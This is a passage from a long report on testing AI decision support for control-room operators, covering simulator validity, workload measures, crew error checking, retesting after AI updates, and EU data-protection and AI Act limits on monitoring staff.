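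Operators had similar overall error rates on Rancor and in the full-scale simulator, but they made different kinds of errors. On Rancor, they made an error in 35% of tasks that required continuous adjustment, such as controlling a temperature, compared with 5% in the full-scale simulator. In the full-scale simulator they mostly left steps out, while on Rancor they more often took a wrong action, such as moving to the next step before finishing the current one.

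The 2022 paper by Park and colleagues reports that the largest gap between the simulators for a single type of task is about sixtyfold. However, several of its published full-scale rates are half what its error counts imply. Based on the counts, the gap is about thirtyfold, still far too large to treat the simulators as interchangeable.

Testing AI support on students could overstate both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, because students have more to gain from correct advice than veterans do and less knowledge to help them reject wrong advice. A sensible compromise is to use students to eliminate confusing displays and then test the remaining designs with professionals. This saves scarce operator time but risks discarding a design that only experts would have used well.

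Routine training is another source of data from professionals. The NRC's SACADA software collects data on operators' performance during simulator training (Chang and Franklin, 2018, *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*). A grid company could do the same and switch the AI on for half the crews, chosen at random. This would take few extra operator hours, but instructors would have to record results consistently and give up some freedom to choose each crew's exercises. Data from professionals don't always transfer either. According to a report prepared for the NRC, findings from one simulator often have limited application elsewhere because of the peculiarities of each plant and study.

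### Why load rises while performance stays the same

Even a trial with enough suitable participants can produce results that seem to conflict. For example, as alarms increase, rated load may rise while decision quality stays the same. Hancock and Matthews (2019) call it an association when measures change together as expected, an insensitivity when one changes and the other doesn't, and a dissociation, in the strict sense, when they move in opposite directions. Many researchers use "dissociation" for both kinds of mismatch.

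The mismatch can come from how operators respond to the extra work:

| Response to more alarms | Rated load | Decisions | Where it may show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work harder | Rises | Stay good | Slower answers on a second task |
| Drop some checks | Stays level | Stay good until a dropped check matters | Process score |
| Give up on part of the task | May fall | Get worse | Unanswered alarms in the log |

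An operator who skips checks looks the most comfortable on the first two measures but may be the most dangerous. If the neighbouring line is nearly always free, an operator can go months without checking it before this causes an overload.

People also adjust the task, and may not notice the effort this takes. Matthews and colleagues describe a driving simulator experiment in which people rated their effort lower when lanes were wider, even though they drove considerably faster. AI support could have a similar effect if operators respond to easier decisions by taking on more work. Performance and load can also rise together when a task is absorbing, as in some video games.

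Some puzzling eye-tracking results may be explained by people giving up when a task gets too hard. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* describes a listening task in virtual reality in which people's pupils narrowed at the hardest level, while their frustration rose sharply. In a version of the video game Pong, pupils were widest at intermediate difficulty, although scores kept falling as the game got harder. If the players had stopped trying at the hardest level, a monitor that relied on pupil size would have indicated a lower workload when they were performing worst.

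The best protection is to record at least a load rating, a process score and the command log for every run, and to examine the pattern across these measures before averaging any of them. This takes hours of expert scoring, and collecting the ratings interrupts the operator again.

### One load, or several?

Different measures of load also disagree with each other, and operators' strategies can't explain why. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues had 150 people carry out four military monitoring scenarios with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. Participants watched for threats, for changes, or for both at once. The researchers recorded brain activity, heart activity, blood flow, blood oxygen and eye movements, and asked participants to rate their load.

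Several measures responded to differences between scenarios, and each gave consistent readings. But the analysis found no general workload factor behind them, and a person who scored high on one measure did not reliably score high on the others. The researchers advise particular caution when using several measures to judge an individual operator.

One explanation is that the instruments are poor, since ratings and body signals also respond to things other than load. But random noise can't be the whole explanation if the individual measures are reliable, because two measures of the same thing with reliabilities of 0.8 would still correlate at about √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.8.

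A reliable instrument can still measure something irrelevant, such as physical fitness. Suppose one operator's load rating rises from 40 to 60 in a harder storm, and heart rate from 80 to 90. A colleague's rating rises from 60 to 80, and heart rate from 60 to 70. Both measures track the storm for both people, yet the person with the higher ratings has the lower heart rate. Comparing changes within each person removes this problem. When Matthews and colleagues did so, heart rate variability and oxygen levels at the front of the brain appeared to reflect a shared factor, which they interpret as effort. This gives some support to better measurement as a solution, but the factor linked only two of the many signals.

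The other interpretation is that load is several different things. In their later review, Matthews and colleagues summarise four simulation studies, including one of nuclear control. Harder tasks raised people's load ratings in all four, but the physiological changes differed between studies. Heart rate variability, which should fall under load, sometimes rose. Poor instruments might obscure a common pattern, but they are unlikely to produce a different one for each type of work.

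Researchers do not even define workload the same way. The review notes that the creators of the NASA-TLX defined it as the cost to a person of reaching a level of performance, while another highly cited work defines it as a balance between demand and capacity. Only the second definition implies an upper limit, the point of overload. The reviewers doubt that even ideal instruments would agree closely enough to be interchangeable, although they leave the question open.

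The evidence suggests that there are several kinds of cognitive load, and imperfect instruments make them harder to tell apart. Averaging the measures into a single load score in a control room is therefore a mistake, because opposite changes can cancel out.

It is safer to choose two or three measures in advance, report them separately, and check whether each one predicts poor decisions in that control room. The check only works if operators make enough poor decisions, so it usually has to be run in a simulator with difficult scenarios. *Human Mental Workload*, a 2022 survey, found that most researchers had used only one or two of ratings, bodily signals and performance, so few existing studies can show which of the three a company could do without.

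### What a simulator leaves out

Realism costs money and takes away some of the researcher's control. Grzeszczuk and colleagues propose moving through four levels as a monitoring system matures:

| Level | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Computer game | Cheap, and volunteers are easy to find | Too far from the job |
| Core task | Procedure trainer | Reproduces the central mechanics | Participants need training |
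| Full simulation | Control tower with a simulated view | Immersive | Expensive |
| Real work | Tests on the job | Shows real behaviour | Can disrupt operations |

At the third level, people called pseudo-pilots may fly the simulated aircraft and talk to the controller over a simulated radio. This reproduces misheard calls and badly timed requests, but each session needs extra staff.

Operators in an emergency exercise are watching for the emergency, even in a perfect replica of their control room, so the measured time to notice it will probably be shorter than in real operation. Mixing in uneventful sessions helps, but it requires many more hours of simulation. If one hour-long session in ten contains a storm, observing 60 storms takes 600 hours.

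Operators in a simulator also know that no customer will lose power. Methods for inducing stress can recreate some of the pressure of a real incident, but not the responsibility. A modest check is to replay real incidents in the simulator with operators who don't know them, and compare their decisions and timing with those in the original logs. The company will have few such incidents, and the original operators may have had information that the logs don't contain.

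Being observed also changes behaviour. An operator may open the grid diagram before accepting every recommendation while a camera is running, but skip it on an ordinary night. If this extra care matters mainly when the AI is on, over-reliance will look rarer than it is, even in a study that observes operators both with and without the AI. Questions during the task can add to the problem. Amazu and colleagues report that some participants in the formaldehyde plant experiment found them intrusive, particularly when they were short of time or facing many alarms.

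Automatic logging is less conspicuous than an observer and leaves fewer gaps. Grzeszczuk and colleagues mention a two-week experiment in a simulated lunar base where even the researchers taking part struggled to fill in short reports regularly. Several ordinary sessions before the measured ones can also make the equipment less noticeable. However, logs contain little information about an operator's reasoning, and each extra session takes operators away from their shifts.

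### When the crew catches the error

Many control rooms rely on people checking each other's work, so individual scores can make a crew look worse or better than it is. In the digital control room data analysed by Park and colleagues, operators or their crewmates corrected 15 of 27 errors in gathering and reporting information. A count of individual errors would include all 27, although only 12 went uncorrected.

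A trial with one person per simulator also misses errors that arise between people. In the same data, four types of task that involve giving instructions to colleagues or contacting others account for 14% of the opportunities for error but 84 of the 189 errors (44%). Rancor and the Compact Nuclear Simulator could not record any errors of these types. Most of these figures come from the older analogue control rooms, so the share may differ in newer ones.

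AI support can weaken the protection that a second person provides. Suppose an operator and a colleague each miss 20% of wrong AI recommendations. If they check independently, both will miss only 4%. If they rely on the same AI explanation, they may miss the same ones, and the figure could approach 20%. Multiplying their individual error rates would then understate the crew's error rate by up to a factor of five.

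To separate individual performance from the crew's, researchers can score each person's contribution as well as the crew's final action, and record who noticed an error and how. But a crew of three then counts as one case, so detecting a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between separate groups would take 128 crews, or 384 operators. Testing each crew in both conditions could reduce this to about 32 crews, which is still more than many companies employ.

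### When the AI changes after the test

A validation applies to the version that operators used. If a company tests five successive versions in 60 storms each and sees no failures, it can use all 300 storms to claim an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate only if the updates did not change that rate. For the latest version alone, the bound is 5%.

An update can make the AI more accurate without improving operators' decisions. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10% of cases and operators catch 60% of its errors, so they miss wrong advice in 4% of cases. The new version is wrong in 5% of cases, but its errors are more plausible and operators catch only 20% of them. They still miss wrong advice in 4% of cases, although a supplier's accuracy test would show that the AI's error rate had halved.

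Small changes to the display can also affect how operators perform. While preparing the formaldehyde plant experiment, the researchers found that a participant had pressed the emergency button by mistake because another button had the same colour scheme. They made the emergency button blue, but another participant then pressed it when trying to close a diagram, because the close button was also blue. Amazu and colleagues recommend retraining operators after each update, especially if the terminology changes, and measuring workload and situation awareness again.

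Repeating all sixty storms after every update would be the safest policy, but each repeat would take 20 hours of simulator time, plus the time needed for scoring. With monthly updates, that would be 240 simulator hours a year. Operators would also start to recognise the scenarios, so the company would have to keep writing new ones.

A cheaper method is to run stored cases through both versions and compare the advice. If it changes in 40 of 1,000 cases, the company can build a short trial around those cases, add a few new planted errors, and save the full trial for changes in what the AI does or how operators use it. But stored cases show only how the AI's output has changed. An operator who has heard that the new version is better may check it less, even where its advice is the same, so every short trial should also include some cases that the update didn't affect.

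The company can also freeze a tested version and release updates in batches, perhaps twice a year. That makes thorough testing affordable, but operators have to work with known faults for longer. If an urgent correction has to go in before the full trial, the company could restrict the AI to previously tested situations until the new results are ready.

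## What limits the use of these measures on staff at work?

A company that has to retest its operators after every major AI update might prefer to measure them continuously, on real shifts. It could use the same sensors and questionnaires as a study, but its operators would be in a different position from study volunteers, who can leave without giving a reason and whose careers the researchers don't control. An employer decides on shifts, promotions and dismissals, and could use load records for all of them.

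### Consent and health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) accepts consent only if a person can freely refuse. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, considers free refusal unlikely when an employer asks. If one operator on a shift of four declines to wear a chest strap, everyone in the room can see who refused. Yet the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say that emotion recognition at work requires consent under data protection law, as well as consultation with workers or their representatives. A company that relies on consent alone may find that the consent is invalid. The company should check what other legal basis it has and give operators who refuse a real alternative, such as a questionnaire.

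The GDPR also prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, a duty under employment law or occupational medicine. Health data are personal data that reveal something about a person's physical or mental health. The heart recording behind a load score could show an irregular heartbeat, so a company should treat the recording as health data, even though the score itself may reveal little. Software that sorted operators by suspected illness might also count as high-risk AI. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the similar example of AI that infers the stage of patients' illness from the way they walk.

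The EU's AI Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR, which counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The European Commission lists heartbeats, EEG, eye tracking, voice and typing rhythm as possible biometric data under the Act. An EEG recording that a company uses only to estimate load can therefore fall under the Act's rules on biometric data even if it identifies nobody.

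### Is cognitive load an emotion?

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's original proposal of 2021 did not include this ban, and Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) welcomes the addition. The European Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, so it doesn't affect a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX. Its guidelines treat the states that researchers measure in control rooms differently:

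| State inferred from biometric data | Position in the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Outside the ban, because it is a physical state |
| Stress or anxiety | No general monitoring; an exception if it would pose a specific danger |
| Boredom or lack of concentration | The same exception for a specific danger |
| Cognitive load | Not mentioned in the definition of emotions or its examples |

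The guidelines are not binding, and only the courts can settle what the ban covers. There is a good argument that it doesn't cover cognitive load, since people can do hard mental arithmetic without feeling any emotion. But the Commission wants "emotion" interpreted broadly, and its examples of banned systems include one that infers students' interest and attention. Heart rate and pupil size respond to both effort and threat, so a company whose software can't distinguish the two may still fall under the ban, even if it calls the output "load".

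CODA, the air traffic project, tracks workload, fatigue, stress and vigilance, so a company adopting its software would have to examine each separately. Grzeszczuk and colleagues are working on a simulator for detecting controllers' fatigue early by analysing the sentiment in their voices. This case is also borderline, because the ban does not cover detecting fatigue but may cover inferring sentiment from a voice. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, so the question becomes pressing only when a company wants to use such a tool on shifts.

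The safety exception is narrow. According to the European Commission, it covers threats to life and health, and the employer must show that no less intrusive method would work. Monitoring must be limited in time, scale and the people it covers. The Commission gives work with dangerous machines or chemicals as examples of a specific danger, which could include work in a process plant. An air traffic control centre also has a strong case. A grid company would have to show that an operator's stress could endanger people, for example by cutting power to a hospital, and not just damage equipment. A company would have to meet these conditions before using AI4REALNET's heart-based module, which classifies operators' stress levels, on live shifts.

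Even then, the employer may not use the data to assess the operator's performance. A permitted emotion recognition system also counts as high-risk AI, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* places purely physical states such as fatigue outside that category.

Measuring stress may be easier to justify in simulator training. The European Commission allows a call centre to use emotion recognition for personal training if the human resources department never sees the results and they have no effect on the working relationship. A grid company could use the same reasoning to measure operators' stress during a simulated storm. Measuring stress would be much harder to justify in a simulator test that operators must pass to keep their jobs.

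### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

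Neither article sets a maximum load, a minimum share of AI errors that operators must catch, or a time limit for taking over. The only number in Article 14 is for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match. Nothing in the Act determines whether oversight is effective if, for example, operators keep their correct answer in only 4 of 10 cases where the AI gives wrong advice. Reliance tests with planted errors could supply evidence, but the company would have to choose and defend its own pass mark.

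The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff in AI, so companies must support their learning but needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

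According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the annex covers AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Railways and air traffic are not on that list. For aviation, the EU only has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes more detailed rules for the sector.

Whether a grid assistant counts as a safety component depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. The European Parliament and Council do not treat AI intended solely to assist users or optimise performance as fulfilling a safety function. A supplier could describe the storm assistant as a convenient way to compare switching operations, but that might not be enough to exclude it, because the definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property.

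Systems on the market before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore use an older assistant for years without the duty applying, and would have a reason to avoid major updates.

Using load records to evaluate staff can also bring a system under the high-risk rules. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, AI that heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers may be high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision. Control-centre software that ranks staff performance using load estimates and decision logs could therefore be high-risk in any industry.

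### Load records after an accident

Suppose the storm operator loses the line, and investigators obtain 28 load estimates, one for every half minute up to the deadline at minute 14. If each estimate has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating overload and the errors are independent, there is a 76% chance of at least one false overload reading (1 − 0.95²⁸). Someone who already suspects that the operator panicked will probably find a reading that seems to confirm it.

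An investigator might hold either a high or a low reading against the operator, taking high load as evidence of poor coping and low load as evidence of inattention. The readings could also help the operator by supporting a claim that the company had understaffed the shift. Because the estimates are so uncertain, they shouldn't decide the matter either way. The command log, the alarms and the AI's advice are better evidence of what the operator faced.

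An employer's promise to keep load records confidential doesn't bind a court. In aviation, EU Regulation 996/2010 restricts the use of voice recordings from inside air traffic control units for purposes other than safety investigations, but the competent authority can still order disclosure if it decides the benefits outweigh the harm to future investigations. The regulation doesn't cover power grids, so a grid company should tell operators before it starts recording that it may have to hand over the data.

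### Whom does monitoring protect?

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), describe a forklift driver whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague. There is no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that those who design, make and deploy such technology, not the workers, must be accountable for the risks it creates. In a control room, this argument supports recording the AI's version, the data it received and the advice it gave, which protects operators without measuring their pulse.

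Grzeszczuk and colleagues, one of whom has worked as a tower controller, argue for monitoring the operators as well, because mental fatigue can build up without the person noticing. Eye-tracking data can also reveal a badly arranged workstation. But they acknowledge that staff may fear that constant monitoring will be used to evaluate and remove them. They recommend introducing it gradually and openly, as a support for operators.

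Even if a company tells operators how it uses their data today, a later manager could change the purpose. The European Commission also warns that wearing monitoring devices continuously may increase stress at work, the very strain they are supposed to detect. Whether monitoring protects staff depends mostly on how the company responds to a high reading. Giving the operator a break or bringing in a second operator would help, but if high readings went into personnel files, staff would learn to avoid them.

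AI4REALNET's developers hope that monitoring will make operators more willing to accept AI. Greater acceptance would benefit an employer that has invested in the technology, but it would benefit staff only if the AI warrants it. The European Parliament and Council cite data indicating that the original duty to train staff in AI added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller companies. They also report that, in stakeholders' experience, strict training obligations would not suit every company.

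### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator is useful because it tends to change with something harder to measure. Once people's pay or reputation depends on the indicator, they look for the easiest way to improve the number, and the connection weakens. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

Suppose a company examines 100 overloads and finds that operators correctly diagnosed 45 of the 50 whose alarms they acknowledged quickly, but only 35 of the 50 whose alarms they acknowledged slowly. It sets a target for quick acknowledgement. Operators start clicking before they read, and quick acknowledgements rise to 95 out of 100. They correctly diagnose 76 of those 95 and 4 of the other 5. The total is still 80, but the success rate is now 80% in both groups, so speed no longer indicates who has understood the fault.

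Load ratings are even easier to change. If managers want proof that an expensive assistant has reduced workload, operators may each take, say, 8 points off their NASA-TLX score to please them. In the control centres studied by Fallahi and colleagues, periods of low and high load differed by only 11.3 points, so a reduction of 8 could hide most of a real overload. Managers might then assign more work to people who are already struggling. Operators who want more colleagues on the shift have an incentive to raise their scores instead.

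A target for accepting AI advice can force operators to make mistakes. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, an operator who accepts all the correct advice and rejects all the errors scores 90%. To meet a 95% target, they must also accept at least five wrong recommendations. Such a target also undermines operators' authority to overrule the AI, which Article 26 requires, because they would be penalised for using it.

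### Comparing the safeguards

Companies can reduce these risks in several ways, each of which gives up some information:

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Group-level reporting | Managers singling out one operator | Early warning about an overloaded individual |
| Separation from appraisal | Fear of honest ratings | Use of the data in promotion or discipline |
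| Short retention | Later use for a new purpose | Long-term trends and evidence that might clear an operator |
| Paired indicators | Gains on one measure that hide losses on another | Time, because someone has to collect and score more data |

Group-level reporting works poorly in small teams. If seven operators each have a load score of 45 and one has 85, the average is 50, which hides the person who needs help. When that operator goes on holiday, the average drops to 45, and anyone who knows both averages can work out the missing score: 8 × 50 − 7 × 45 = 85. Afzal and colleagues faced a similar problem in Brisbane, where the three operators' years of experience would probably identify them to any colleague. Combining data from several months or control rooms makes such deductions harder.

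Keeping the scores out of staff appraisals deals more directly with the reason for dishonest ratings. A human factors specialist outside the chain of command could hold the individual scores, show them to the operators, and give managers only findings about displays, staffing and training. The arrangement works only if operators trust it, so a written agreement with their union is better than a manager's assurance. The AI Act allows collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does.

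A company that keeps sensor data only briefly needs an exception for incidents, or it may delete the only data that could support an operator's account. It could, for example, delete raw data after a week but lock them after a serious incident and require both the operator's representative and the investigator to approve access. A court order would still override such an agreement.

Pairing indicators does more to protect the accuracy of the measurements than to protect the operators. Acknowledgement speed should be paired with correct diagnosis, load ratings with reaction times in a simulator, and acceptance of correct advice with rejection of planted errors. Operators can still learn to recognise the planted errors or warn each other about them, so the test cases have to change. Pairing also produces more data about each person, which makes it more important to keep the measurements separate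 from staff appraisal.

Most companies would intrude least on staff by measuring individuals in simulator training and relying on command logs and the AI's records during real shifts. They would lose the chance of a live warning, but Xu and colleagues' results for new pilots suggest that these warnings are not yet reliable enough to justify monitoring everyone's heart at work.
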